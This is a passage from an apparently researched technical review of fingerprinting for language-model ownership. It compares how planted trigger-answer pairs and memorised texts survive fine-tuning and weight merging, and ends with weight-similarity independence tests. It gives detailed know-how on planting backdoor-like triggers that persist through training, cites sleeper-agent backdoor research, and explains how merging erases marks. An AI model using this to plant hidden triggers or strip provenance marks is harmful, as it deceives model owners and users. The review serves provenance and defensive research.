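Whether a fingerprint survives also depends on how well the model learned the pair. Nasery and colleagues compared the fingerprints a model had forgotten with those it had kept. The two groups differed little in how probable their queries and answers had been before planting. After planting, but before fine-tuning began, the model already gave the forgotten answers lower probabilities. If a planted answer is only a few percentage points more probable than the next most likely one, a small change in the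 weights can reverse their order.

### The hedgehog fingerprint

*Instructional Fingerprinting* pairs ten gibberish queries with the same "hedgehog" answer. In the simplest version, the developer trains all the model's weights on these pairs. To imitate customers, the researchers then fine-tuned the fingerprinted models for three epochs, or passes through the data, on each of five instruction datasets. These included Alpaca, Dolly (15,000 examples written by Databricks employees) and 15,000 examples from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

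The plain version survived fine-tuning poorly, with an average FSR between 32% and 44% on ten models of the usual type with 6 to 13 billion weights. Short triggers borrowed from earlier security research did worse. The meaningless token "cf" scored 0% on all ten models, and the phrase "green idea nose" scored between 14% and 30%.

A version for white-box testing scored 100% on every model, but it tests only the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers. The developer trains only this table and a small extra module called an adapter, then publishes the table and keeps the adapter secret. To test a suspect model, the developer combines its embedding table with the secret adapter and the original model's other weights. A score of 100% therefore shows that fine-tuning barely changed the relevant part of the table, not that the suspect model would still answer "hedgehog".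 If a customer used LoRA and left the table unchanged, the model would be certain to pass.

The version for black-box testing puts the gibberish inside a polite conversation in which a user asks an assistant to decrypt a message. This looks more like text the model was already trained on, so the loss starts at about 1 instead of above 3, and training needs to change the model less. The researchers planted this fingerprint in four models by training all the weights, then fine-tuned each model separately on Dolly, ShareGPT and a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, for three epochs each. The FSR was 100% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 75% in the other.

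The gain came with some loss of precision. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama 2 13B gave the hedgehog answer to 36% of queries that merely resembled the real ones, and Llama 2 7B gave it to 20%. Planting the pairs with LoRA hurt the model's benchmark score less than full training did, but later fine-tuning erased the mark more easily.

### Natural questions and less surprising answers

An operator can easily filter out gibberish, so later designers have tried queries that a customer might plausibly send. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) uses ten questions, which can be natural or random. A hash of the questions selects each answer from a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt", which makes it harder to forge an ownership claim afterwards.

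Much of the scheme's design is meant to prepare the fingerprint for later changes to the model. The training data repeat each question with a few random tokens before and after it, under many system prompts, and, for base models, in the chat formats of several model families. They also include ordinary questions on nearby topics with the model's original answers, so that the planted reply does not spread to other questions. A second term in the loss keeps the model's probabilities on these ordinary questions close to their original values. Training stops when every planted answer has a probability of at least 90%.

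Russinovich and colleagues tested the marks on Llama 3 8B, a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it for three epochs on Alpaca and then for three more on medical conversations. Instead of the FSR, they report how many trials an owner needs for a 99% chance of getting at least two different correct answers. One trial is sometimes enough, so a trial must mean asking the whole set of questions. With no system prompt, natural questions needed two trials after Alpaca and three after both datasets, while random questions needed one and two, respectively.

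These trial counts make the fingerprints look more reliable than the equivalent percentages would. If all ten questions are equally likely to work, one trial is enough when each question gets its planted answer about half the time, three are enough at 21%, and twenty-five at 3%. Some harder cases needed even more. When a system prompt told the model to begin every reply with "ANSWER:", natural questions needed 270 trials after fine-tuning on Alpaca. A patient owner with unlimited queries could still detect such a fingerprint, but would probably miss it by asking each question only once.

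The paper concludes that random questions resist fine-tuning better than natural ones. Its results support this for the base model without a system prompt, but show the opposite for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. After three epochs on the medical conversations, random questions needed up to 25 trials, while natural questions needed at most two.

The Perinucleus scheme of Nasery and colleagues also uses natural queries but changes how the developer chooses the answers. The developer has a model write the opening of a sentence, then ranks the possible next tokens by probability. The top tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, form the "nucleus", and the planted answer is one of the next three. For the opening "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", one planted continuation begins "as enzymes in the body". This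 continuation is reasonable, but the model would not normally choose it. On average, the planted token had a probability of 1.4% before training.

The choice of answer greatly affected how many fingerprints survived. Nasery and colleagues planted 1,024 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned the model on Alpaca for two epochs. When English queries had random answers, 40% of the fingerprints survived, compared with 97% when they had Perinucleus answers. Fingerprints with natural queries can therefore survive fine-tuning if the planted answer is one that ordinary training is unlikely to suppress. However, an unrelated model is more likely to give such an answer by chance.

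Those figures come from models fingerprinted without the measures that protect general ability. When ordinary data was mixed in and the weights were pulled back at each step, the average benchmark score rose from 58.0 to 61.1, but the share of fingerprints that survived fell from 97% to 77%. For fingerprints with random answers, it fell from 40% to 9%. The protective measures keep the model from learning the pairs as firmly, so fine-tuning removes them more easily.

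Adding more pairs has a similar effect, because the model learns each one less firmly. Even so, more than 60% of 8,192 pairs survived, or about 5,000. Nasery and colleagues also tried repeatedly simulating a short fine-tuning run on unrelated data while planting the pairs, and adjusting the weights so that the pairs would survive it. This raised survival from 97.1% to 99.3% for 1,024 pairs but required more computation.

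### Editing the weights directly

*FPEdit* plants query-answer pairs by solving an equation for a small part of the model. The queries are short phrases in capitals, and the answers are words the model would not normally connect with them. For example, "TAXONOMIC GENUS" leads to "CANIS", and "CELEBRITY ANALOGY" to "STEPHEN CURRY".

The method relies on earlier research suggesting that certain layers of a language model work like a lookup table. A weight matrix *W* receives a list of activations *k* (the "key") and turns it into an output *v* (the "value"). The developer records the key *k*∗ that the secret phrase produces and searches for a value *v*∗ that would make the model give the planted answer. The remaining task is to find the change Δ to the matrix that connects the two:

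$$\min_{\Delta}\ \|(W+\Delta)k_* - v_*\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2 + \|\Delta K_p\|^2$$

The first term makes the phrase lead to its answer, and the second keeps the change small. *K*ₚ contains the keys of the pairs already planted, so the third term protects those pairs. The change must also leave the layer's output unchanged for a large sample of ordinary text. The researchers applied this method to five or six layers of each model and planted ten pairs in Llama 2 7B in under two minutes.

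They tested the result on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-J 6B. They fine-tuned each marked model for three epochs on each of the GPT-4 version of Alpaca, ShareGPT and Dolly, once with all the weights and once with LoRA. The FSR was 100% before fine-tuning and between 94% and 100% afterwards in all 24 combinations. It stayed at 96% or higher when they fine-tuned on 69,000 financial questions and answers instead.

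*FPEdit* credits this durability to the narrowness of the edit and argues that ordinary training leaves fragile memories. Its own comparison suggests a different explanation, that editing planted the pairs more completely, and does not show that editing made them harder to erase. When the researchers planted the same ten pairs by ordinary training, the average FSR was 73% before any further fine-tuning, 78% after full fine-tuning and 74% after LoRA. (Three of the figures behind the 78% match another method's exactly and may be a copying error, but the average without them is 77%.) The trained marks were weaker from the start but barely faded.

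The edit also failed with gibberish queries, whose FSR was about 7% before fine-tuning. A developer therefore cannot simply combine the query that best survives ordinary training with the most precise planting method.

### Contradictions and memorised news

The remaining designs work without a fixed list of questions and answers. In *CTCC*, the trigger is a contradiction between two turns of a conversation. A user might say "I don't like drinking water" and later mention having drunk three bottles that day. The model learns to give a set reply whenever this happens. Its training data consist of 500 contradictory conversations, 500 that start the same way but continue consistently, and 1,000 ordinary ones. About half of the conversations used to test the trigger are new to the model, so a high score means it has learned the rule and not just memorized the training conversations.

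The researchers planted this rule with LoRA over twelve epochs, after which the FSR was 100% on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They then fine-tuned each model, again with LoRA, for two epochs on 6,000 ShareGPT conversations, two epochs on Dolly or one epoch on Alpaca. The FSR was still between 78% and 100% in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but it fell to 41% for Llama 2 7B after Alpaca. The paper does not explain why one epoch of Alpaca lowered the FSR so much on Llama 2 7B and not at all on the other two models.

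Instead of planting an answer, *EverTracer* has the developer train the model on 100 ordinary news articles and later check whether a suspect model has memorised them. A model that has memorised a passage gives it a noticeably higher probability than it gives to slightly reworded versions. Some passages are more predictable than others, so the developer also trains a reference model on 1,000 similar articles and subtracts its result. On fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, this correction raised the detection rate from 12–16% to 76–79%.

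The method requires the suspect model's token probabilities, which many services do not provide. Its "FSR" is also defined differently, as the share of the 100 articles that the test recognises at a 5% false-positive rate on unseen articles, so an unmarked model should score about 5%. Marked models scored between 97% and 100% before fine-tuning. After the same LoRA fine-tuning as in *CTCC*, they scored between 15% and 98%, depending on the model, the dataset and the developer's choice of news collection.

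Even the lowest score, 15%, is some evidence of a match. If the articles are independent, chance would produce 15 or more recognitions out of 100 less than once in a thousand tests. But scores vary so widely that it is hard to predict how well a given mark will survive fine-tuning. Mistral 7B, marked with one of the news collections, scored 94% after fine-tuning on either ShareGPT or Dolly but 15% after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

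### Why the papers disagree

Several of these papers also test earlier schemes, and their results for the hedgehog fingerprint range from complete survival to none. The results below are all for the black-box version, which hides the gibberish in a conversation, after fine-tuning on the ShareGPT, Dolly and Alpaca datasets or close variants.

| Source of the result | How the testers planted the mark | Later fine-tuning | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
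|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Instructional Fingerprinting* | All weights | 3 epochs | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| *FPEdit* | All weights | 3 epochs, all weights | 52.5–86.3% | 66.3–91.3% | 100% (Instruct) |
| *FPEdit* | All weights | 3 epochs, LoRA | 32.5–65% | 85–100% | 100% (Instruct) |
| *CTCC* | LoRA | 1–2 epochs, LoRA | 0% | 75–100% | 0% |

The zeros come from the lightest fine-tuning in the table, so the amount of later training cannot explain them. The most likely cause is how the testers planted the fingerprint. *CTCC* used LoRA for every scheme to keep the comparison even, although the original paper had already found that LoRA makes this fingerprint easier to erase.

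*CTCC* acknowledges the discrepancy and mentions LoRA as one possible reason. It also says that the original black-box version scored only about 40%, in line with some of *CTCC*'s own results. But that figure is for the plain version, without the conversation. The version that *CTCC* tested scored 100% on Llama 2 7B in the original paper.

Random sampling of answers probably explains much of the gap between the original results and those in *FPEdit*, which used the original researchers' own marked models for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The original score of 100% comes from always taking the most probable token. For Llama 2 7B after Dolly, the original paper also reports 91% at a temperature of 0.7, while *FPEdit* found 52.5% at a temperature of 1. Scores would fall this way if fine-tuning made the planted answer less probable but still left it the most probable one. The two groups did their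 own fine-tuning, though, so other differences may have contributed.

Results for Chain & Hash conflict more sharply. Russinovich and colleagues could still verify their fingerprints after two rounds of fine-tuning, but *CTCC* reports an FSR of 0% for the scheme in all nine combinations of model and dataset. *EverTracer* reports the same zeros and three more for another model. It does not independently confirm *CTCC*'s findings, because the two papers share a lead researcher and their results for the older schemes are identical wherever they overlap.

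The copy of Chain & Hash in those tests was probably much weaker than the original. *CTCC* describes it as ten question-and-answer pairs planted with LoRA, under the same settings as its own scheme. If those settings included the twelve epochs, the model was trained on 120 examples for Chain & Hash, counting repeats, and 24,000 for CTCC. The model did learn the Chain & Hash pairs, with an FSR of 90% to 100% before fine-tuning, but perhaps only barely. The original method repeats each pair many times in varied contexts and continues training until every answer is highly probable.

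The measurements differ as well. Russinovich and colleagues allow repeated trials, so they would count a planted answer that appears in a fifth of samples as a success, but the same answer could easily fail a test that compares one answer per question. They also let the owner adjust the prompt format when testing the fine-tuned base model, which gives the fingerprint a better chance of being detected.

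Nasery and colleagues modelled their English queries with random answers on Chain & Hash, and between 9% and 40% of these fingerprints survived two epochs of fine-tuning on Alpaca. This was not an exact copy of the scheme either, because they planted 1,024 pairs instead of ten and used random tokens as answers. Together, the results suggest that fine-tuning substantially weakens fingerprints that pair natural questions with arbitrary answers, but does not necessarily erase them. The zero survival rates are better evidence about lightly trained copies than about the original scheme.

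Researchers' results for a rival's scheme therefore deserve less weight than they usually get, especially when the researchers changed how the fingerprint was planted. Their results for their own scheme are biased the other way, because they use the settings that suit it best. *FPEdit* has the highest scores across several models, but those scores also come from the scheme's designers.

### How light the fine-tuning is

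All of these tests use supervised fine-tuning on fairly small sets of examples. *CTCC* and *EverTracer* fine-tune the model on between 12,000 and 52,000 examples, counting repeats, and the tests in *FPEdit* reach 156,000 with the Alpaca data. This matches fairly well how a hobbyist or small company would adapt a model. But a large company building a product on somebody else's model may first continue the original training on billions of tokens of text or code, then fine-tune the result, and finish with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better attempts at tasks.

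*Instructional Fingerprinting* reports a distance of about 4 between Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, a chatbot made by fine-tuning that model on ShareGPT conversations. The distance was 93 for Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on a large amount of code. Most fingerprint tests use fine-tuning similar to Vicuna's. Neither Vicuna nor Code Llama contained a planted fingerprint, so these distances don't show whether one would have survived.

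The two-stage test by Russinovich and colleagues comes closer to the heavier case. It used three epochs of Alpaca followed by three of about 100,000 medical conversations, for a total of about 450,000 examples. The second stage did not always make the results worse. For natural questions under the "ANSWER:" prompt, the number of trials fell from 270 after Alpaca to 24 after the medical data. It rose under most of the other prompts, in one case from two to 35. Because the changes went in both directions, the test gives no clear rate of decay to project to longer training.

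Nasery and colleagues measured how the share of surviving fingerprints changed with the number of Alpaca examples used in fine-tuning. The share fell almost logarithmically, by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the data. If that trend continued, a fingerprint could survive far more training than any of these tests used, because ten more doublings would multiply the data by about a thousand. But the measurements stop at the size of Alpaca, and new kinds of training may not follow the same curve.

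Research on backdoors, secret triggers that change a model's behaviour, gives some reason to think planted fingerprints can survive fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) as evidence that a backdoor can persist through further training as long as the trainers don't know the trigger. They add that the study involved only two backdoors, whereas a fingerprint may consist of thousands of pairs, each learned less firmly.

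## Planted fingerprints after model merging

Merging weakens a planted pair directly, because the merged model keeps only part of the change that planted it, whereas fine-tuning weakens the pair only as a side effect of learning something else. Merging is also fast. In *Have You Merged My Model?*, the first study of how such marks survive merging, Cong, He and colleagues (2024) combined two models of 7 billion weights in about a minute and a half on a GPU and in two to thirteen minutes on a CPU.

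### Merging as arithmetic

Almost every published test merges models that started from the same base. A common pair is the chat version of Llama 2 7B and WizardMath, a model that another group fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B to solve mathematics problems. The software subtracts the base's weights from each parent's weights. The result, called a "task vector", contains everything that parent learned after leaving the base. The merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of these differences:

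$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here *θ*ᵢ is the weights of parent *i*, and *α*ᵢ is the share that the person merging the models gives it. The shares usually add up to 1, in which case the base cancels out and the result is a weighted average of the parents.

When an owner plants a fingerprint in one parent model, the change that carries it is part of that parent's difference from the base model. If the parent's share of the merge is 0.3, the merged model keeps 30% of that change. The other parents were not trained on the fingerprint's trigger and response, so they make an ordinary answer to the trigger more likely.

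A mark survives merging more easily if the developer plants it in the base model, because every parent later made from that base starts with the mark and averaging the parents does not dilute it. The tests below cover the harder case, in which a marked parent is merged with models that lack its mark.

### When the planted answer stops winning

A language model computes a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. If one token leads another by *x*, it is *e*ˣ times as probable. Suppose the marked parent gives the planted answer a lead of *m* over the ordinary answer, and the other parent gives the ordinary answer a lead of *n*. If the weights change only a little, the scores change roughly in proportion, so the merged model's lead is close to the weighted average of its parents' leads. With a share of *α* for the marked parent, the planted answer wins as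 long as

$$\alpha m - (1-\alpha)n > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha > \frac{n}{m+n}$$

With *n* = 2, the threshold is 2/10, or 0.2, for *m* = 8 and 2/5, or 0.4, for *m* = 3. The table gives the lead in each merged model and, in brackets, the probability that random sampling picks the planted answer over the ordinary one.

| Share of the marked parent | *m* = 8, *n* = 2 | *m* = 3, *n* = 2 |
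|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no merge) | 8 (99.97%) | 3 (95%) |
| 0.5 | 3 (95%) | 0.5 (62%) |
| 0.4 | 2 (88%) | 0 (50%) |
| 0.3 | 1 (73%) | −0.5 (38%) |
| 0.2 | 0 (50%) | −1 (27%) |
| 0.1 | −1 (27%) | −1.5 (18%) |

Testing before the merge barely distinguishes these two marks. Both score 100% if the tester always takes the most probable token, although one tolerates twice as much dilution as the other.

The example also shows why success can collapse over a narrow range of shares. When the tester always takes the most probable token, each query switches from success to failure at its own threshold. If all the queries have similar leads, they switch at almost the same share. With *n* = 2 and leads between 2 and 3, every threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.5, so the FSR falls from 100% to zero as the share drops from 0.5 to 0.4. A longer answer makes the fall steeper, because every token in it has to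 be the most probable one at its position.

Real models are more complicated, because the effects of large weight changes do not simply add together and popular merging methods do more than average the weights.

### Trimming, sign conflicts and random dropping

Parent models often change the same weight in opposite directions. TIES, a merging method designed to reduce this interference, works in three steps. First, it keeps only the largest of each parent's changes from the base model (typically the top 20%) and sets the rest to zero. Then, for each weight, it multiplies the remaining changes by the parents' shares, adds them up, and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the changes that have that sign.

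TIES can strengthen or weaken a fingerprint. Suppose the marked parent has a share of 0.3 in the merge and raised a certain weight by 0.010. If the other parent's change to that weight was small enough to be trimmed, TIES averages only the marked parent's change and adds the full 0.010, while plain averaging would add about 0.003. But if the other parent lowered the weight by 0.006, the weighted total is 0.003 − 0.0042 = −0.0012, so TIES discards the marked parent's change and applies the full −0.006. Trimming, the first step, can also remove a faint mark spread over many weights.

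DARE processes each parent's weight changes before another merging method combines them. It keeps a random share *q* of the changes, sets the rest to zero and divides those it keeps by *q* to compensate. If a fingerprint depends on *K* equal contributions, its total strength stays the same on average, with a typical relative error of √((1 − *q*)/(*qK*)). With *q* = 0.4, the error is about 1% for 10,000 contributions and 39% for ten. DARE should therefore have little effect on a fingerprint spread over the whole model, but could by chance erase or strengthen one that depends on a handful of weights.

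### The hedgehog fingerprint in two directions

Cong and colleagues planted the hedgehog fingerprint in Llama 2 Chat and merged the marked model with WizardMath. With plain averaging, none of the eight fingerprint queries worked when the marked model's share of the merge was 0.3 or less. Three worked at 0.4, six at 0.5 and all eight at 0.6. With TIES merging, four worked at a share of 0.1, and all eight worked at 0.3 and above.

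They concluded that the fingerprint withstands merging because it scored 100% in every merged model that reached at least 70% of Llama 2 Chat's rate of refusing harmful requests and 70% of WizardMath's mathematics score. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, at shares from 0.1 to 0.8, only four merges of the fingerprinted model met both thresholds, and all four used TIES, with or without DARE. Each ability test also had just 50 questions, and one merge made by plain averaging, in which the fingerprint also scored 100%, missed the mathematics threshold by less than one question.

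An older kind of mark did worse in the same study. It makes a model print a set sentence when run at full numerical precision and behave normally when quantized. Plain averaging mostly removed the mark unless the marked parent had a share of 0.9. When TIES was combined with DARE, the rescaling instead made the merged model print the sentence in reply to almost everything at most shares, even when quantized.

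Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MERGEPRINT*, repeated the hedgehog test with each parent marked in turn. With the mark in Llama 2 Chat and equal shares, the FSR was 15% under plain averaging and 99% under TIES. With the mark in WizardMath, it was 8% under plain averaging and zero under TIES. Even when the marked WizardMath had a share of 0.7, the FSR was only 14% under TIES, compared with 97% under averaging. Llama 2 Chat probably has the larger changes, so its signs prevail in most conflicts, whichever parent carries the mark. Consistent with this, the models merged with TIES kept the chat model's safety training even when its share was small.

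The 15% is also lower than the six out of eight that Cong and colleagues found for the same pair merged in equal shares. Cong and colleagues counted any reply that contained the planted word, while Yamabe and colleagues required the reply to begin with it and sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

### How quickly other marks fall

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the most complete set of measurements in *DNF*. Their trigger combines a style with a hidden cue, such as a request in Shakespearean prose that also contains certain words, and the intended answer is always "I AM A LIVE". They planted this fingerprint in three models and merged each with an unmarked partner of the same architecture. The table shows the FSR for the Shakespearean version.

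| Share of the marked parent | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, TIES | Llama 3 8B Instruct, average | Llama 3 8B Instruct, TIES | Falcon3 7B Instruct, average | Falcon3 7B Instruct, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 99% | 87% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 66% | 94% | 1% | 90% | 77% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 59% | 0% | 78% | 18% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 22% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 100% |
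| 0.1 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0% | 100% |

Under averaging, the FSR drops sharply in all three columns. The largest drop is for Llama 3, from 87% to 1% as the share goes from 0.5 to 0.4. This is expected from the threshold example for a mark with one fixed answer and many similar queries. Under TIES the drop is smaller, and Falcon3 shows no drop, perhaps because the partner's training hardly changed the weights that carry the mark.

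The pairs that *FPEdit* edits directly into a model began to fail earlier, with less of the other model mixed in. *FPEdit* merged a marked Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 Chat and reports an FSR of 100% at a ratio of 9:1, 99% at 8:2 and 58% at 7:3. In the example, a threshold near 0.7 means that the chat model preferred its ordinary answers more than twice as strongly as the marked model preferred the planted ones. The tests stop at 7:3, so they do not cover the equal mixtures that other papers treat as the standard case.

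Comparisons with other methods complicate the case for editing. The same ten pairs, planted by ordinary training, scored 52% before merging and 49% after a 7:3 merge. Merging therefore cut editing's lead from 48 percentage points to 9. UTF, whose queries are made of undertrained tokens, stayed at 100% throughout. *FPEdit* suggests that the clean partner barely responds to such tokens, which would make *n* very small and put the threshold close to zero.

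Chain & Hash, which pairs natural questions with hashed answers, has the worst record of surviving merging. In *DNF*, its fingerprints had largely disappeared when the two models had equal shares under averaging, and when the fingerprinted model's share was 0.6 under TIES. *EverTracer* found them much weakened at a share of 0.7 when merging Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version, and *CTCC* found them ineffective even at 0.8 when merging Llama 2 7B with WizardMath. Natural questions are a disadvantage in merging because the other model already has a firm answer to them.

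As in the fine-tuning tests, however, the three papers, all with the same lead researcher, used LoRA copies that were probably weaker than the original. The original could well last longer, but its training stops when the fingerprint answer reaches 90% probability, a log-odds lead of only about 2.2 over all other answers combined. That is not a large margin if the other model in the merge gives high probability to a different answer.

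In this group's tests, the durability of the hedgehog fingerprint depended heavily on the model. When planted with LoRA, it was much more durable than Chain & Hash on Mistral 7B, but it failed under TIES on Llama 2 7B. The two models differed in the same way after fine-tuning, which suggests that LoRA planted the fingerprint less firmly in Llama 2.

### Training against a simulated merge

Yamabe and colleagues designed their scheme, MergePrint, so that the planted answer would win even at a small share. The owner cannot know which partners someone will choose, so the base model stands in for them. During training, the software builds a diluted copy of the owner's model at every step:

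$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{owner}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

It then adjusts the owner's weights until this copy gives the planted answer. With *α* = 0.1, the copy keeps only a tenth of the difference between the owner's model and the base. In the threshold example, the copy gives the planted answer only if 0.1*m* exceeds 0.9*n*, so the owner's lead *m* must be more than nine times *n*, or above 18 when *n* is 2.

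Forcing such a lead onto an arbitrary query could damage the model, so the owner first searches for a query that suits the answer. The search starts from a random string and replaces one token at a time, using a technique that other researchers developed for attacking chatbots. The string must make a diluted copy more likely to give the answer while leaving the base model unlikely to give it. Without the second condition, the query might work on any model in the family, and the owner would get false matches. The resulting query is about 174 characters of near-gibberish. Planting the query and answer then took 18 training steps, and the whole procedure took about eight minutes.

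Yamabe and colleagues planted the answer "transformer" in WizardMath as a fingerprint, then merged the model with Llama 2 Chat at shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The fingerprint success rate (FSR) was 100% at every share, under both averaging and TIES, with and without DARE. When they planted a fingerprint in Llama 2 Chat instead, the lowest FSR was 86%, for averaging at a share of 0.1. None of the seven models without a fingerprint gave the planted answer.

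Success depended heavily on the form of the answer. In merges with equal shares, single words succeeded every time, random ten-word sentences 66% of the time and random strings of characters never. Yamabe and colleagues explain that random strings are too improbable for a model to learn in a few steps, and that ordinary continuations compete with the planted words towards the end of a sentence. But an owner can plant several one-word answers. When the team put twenty pairs in one model, seventeen still worked at least 96% of the time after an equal merge.

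The scheme failed in one pairing, in which the owner's mathematics model, Abel, was merged with Shisa, a Japanese model also based on Mistral 7B. The mark mostly survived averaging, but under TIES it worked at a share of 0.1 and almost never at 0.3 or above. A weighted average of leads could not produce that pattern. Yamabe and colleagues point out that the merge itself had failed, since at equal shares the mathematics score was 0.06 under TIES and 0.42 under averaging. They argue that nobody would want a model that had lost Abel's ability, so the owner loses little when the mark disappears.

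### Memorised stories and news

In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained models on more than 300 short texts about two invented families. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each text and measures how many words its continuation shares with the real second half. The team merged a marked Llama 2 7B with WizardMath using averaging and TIES, with and without DARE, and report a success rate near 100% at every mixing ratio they tried.

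That percentage can't be compared with the others in this section because it is an AUC for telling the family texts from control texts. Guessing would give 50%, and an unmarked Llama 2 scored 55%. A result near 100% means that the merged model still continued the family stories noticeably better than the control texts, which it can do without reproducing any of them exactly. A trigger-response test gives no credit for a response that is only close. *KinGuard* plots its AUC alongside the trigger success rates of older schemes, which makes the older schemes look worse than a common measure would.

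Heavy repetition may also have helped, since the models were trained on the stories 300 times. The researchers credit the family relationships instead, because a mark made from ordinary news articles did poorly in the same test. Yet *EverTracer* also uses ordinary news articles, and its mark remained effective when the marked Mistral 7B had a share of only 0.1 in the merged model. This may be because *EverTracer* measures token probabilities, which can reveal memorisation too faint to change the wording of an answer.

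### More than two parents

Nearly all of these tests merge two parents of one architecture, with 7 or 8 billion weights each. The threshold example extends to merges of more than two parents. If *N* parents have equal shares and the ordinary answer leads by *n* in every unmarked parent, the planted answer wins only if its lead in the marked parent, *m*, exceeds (*N* − 1)*n*. With *n* = 2, a lead of 8 is enough for four parents but not for five, and a lead of 3 is enough for only two.

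Yamabe and colleagues tested larger merges by starting with a marked WizardMath and adding six other models derived from Llama 2 7B one at a time, always in equal proportions. The mark survived in merges of up to six models under every recipe. Adding the seventh reduced each model's share to about 14%, and the mark disappeared under TIES but not under the other recipes. The seventh model was Swallow, whose developers had continued pretraining Llama 2 on Japanese text. Both failures under TIES therefore involved a partner trained for Japanese. That training may have changed the base's weights much more than ordinary fine-tuning does, so that the partner's changes determined the sign in most conflicts.

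They also merged three parents, two of which carried different marks. WizardMath had learned "transformer", Llama 2 Chat had learned "pikachu", and Vicuna was unmarked. Both marks succeeded at least 93% of the time, even when one of the marked parents had a share of only 0.1. This scheme was built for merging, so the hedgehog fingerprint or an edited pair may not survive among so many parents.

### What a surviving mark says about the mixture

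A match on a merged model is evidence that the marked model is among its ancestors, but it does not show how much that model contributed. The better a mark resists merging, the less useful its success rate is for estimating the proportions. MergePrint's mark in WizardMath scored 100% whether WizardMath's share was 0.1 or 0.9, as did the Shakespearean mark in Falcon3 under TIES.

An intermediate score is not much more informative. An FSR of 58% could come from a 7:3 merge of the kind *FPEdit* tested, from an unmerged model after heavy fine-tuning, or from a merge at a different ratio with a partner that has weaker preferences. An owner could plant several marks of different strength and see which survive, but the threshold at which each disappears would still depend on the unknown partner and recipe. A negative result is equally ambiguous, because most of the marks described here vanish under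 plain averaging while the marked parent still has a share in the merge.

The marks that survived the three-parent merge show that several owners can each obtain a valid match on the same model, and no match rules out the others. A match on a mark planted in a base model is even less informative, since every model descended from that base may carry the same mark.

Knowing each parent's share in the recipe would not settle how much the merged model inherited from each parent. In tests by Cong and colleagues with unmarked models, Llama 2 Chat had a share of 0.1 in two merges with WizardMath. Llama 2 Chat itself refused 78% of harmful requests. The plain average refused only 12%, but the TIES version refused 60%, so it had inherited most of the chat model's safety training.

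A tester who has the weights of the merged model, the base and all the parents can recover each parent's share in a plain average, because the merging formula gives billions of equations with only a few unknowns. Querying a live service doesn't provide comparable information.

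## Natural fingerprints in weights, activations and style

An owner who did not add a fingerprint before release can still compare a suspect model with their own. Two models trained separately would not be expected to end up with the same weights, even with the same architecture and training data, so a close resemblance suggests a common origin. Choosing what to compare is difficult because fine-tuning, pruning and merging change some features much more than others.

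### Why separate training runs produce unrelated weights

Developers fill a new model's weight matrices with random numbers before training. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, which respond to patterns in the activations and pass on a result. The order of the units is arbitrary, because swapping two of them along with all the weights leading into and out of them leaves the model computing exactly the same function. A layer with *h* units has *h*! equivalent orderings. Random starting values make them all equally likely and ordinary training favours none of them, so the assignment of tasks to units is random. A unit that responds to dates might be number 17 in one model and number 9,000 in another.

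Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts with every unit already in place. The simplest way to detect this is to write each model's weights as one long list, *θ*, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\frac{\theta_A\cdot\theta_B}{\|\theta_A\|\,\|\theta_B\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. For two random lists of *d* numbers, it is typically about 1/√*d*, or 0.00001 for 7 billion weights. If fine-tuning adds a change at right angles to the original weights and *r* times as long, the cosine becomes 1/√(1 + *r*²). A change one tenth as long as the original weights gives a cosine of 0.995, and one 1.7 times as long gives 0.5. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that once a model has converged, later training barely changes the direction of its weights.

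### A test with a known error rate

A cosine alone doesn't tell the owner how often unrelated models would score as high. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used the arbitrary order of the units to find out. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. If so, a copy of the first model with its units shuffled is just as likely an outcome of training as the original, and the original should resemble the second model no more than the shuffled copies do. The tester makes *T* shuffled copies and counts how many, *k*, resemble the second model at least as closely as the original does. The p-value, which is the probability of such a high rank by chance, is

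$$p=\frac{k+1}{T+1}$$

This procedure makes the distance between two sets of weights a usable measure, though *Instructional Fingerprinting* had found it unreliable. With 99 shuffled copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. Even Llemma, a mathematics model distantly derived from Llama 2 7B, gets this value, because Llama 2 7B is closer to it than any of the copies are.

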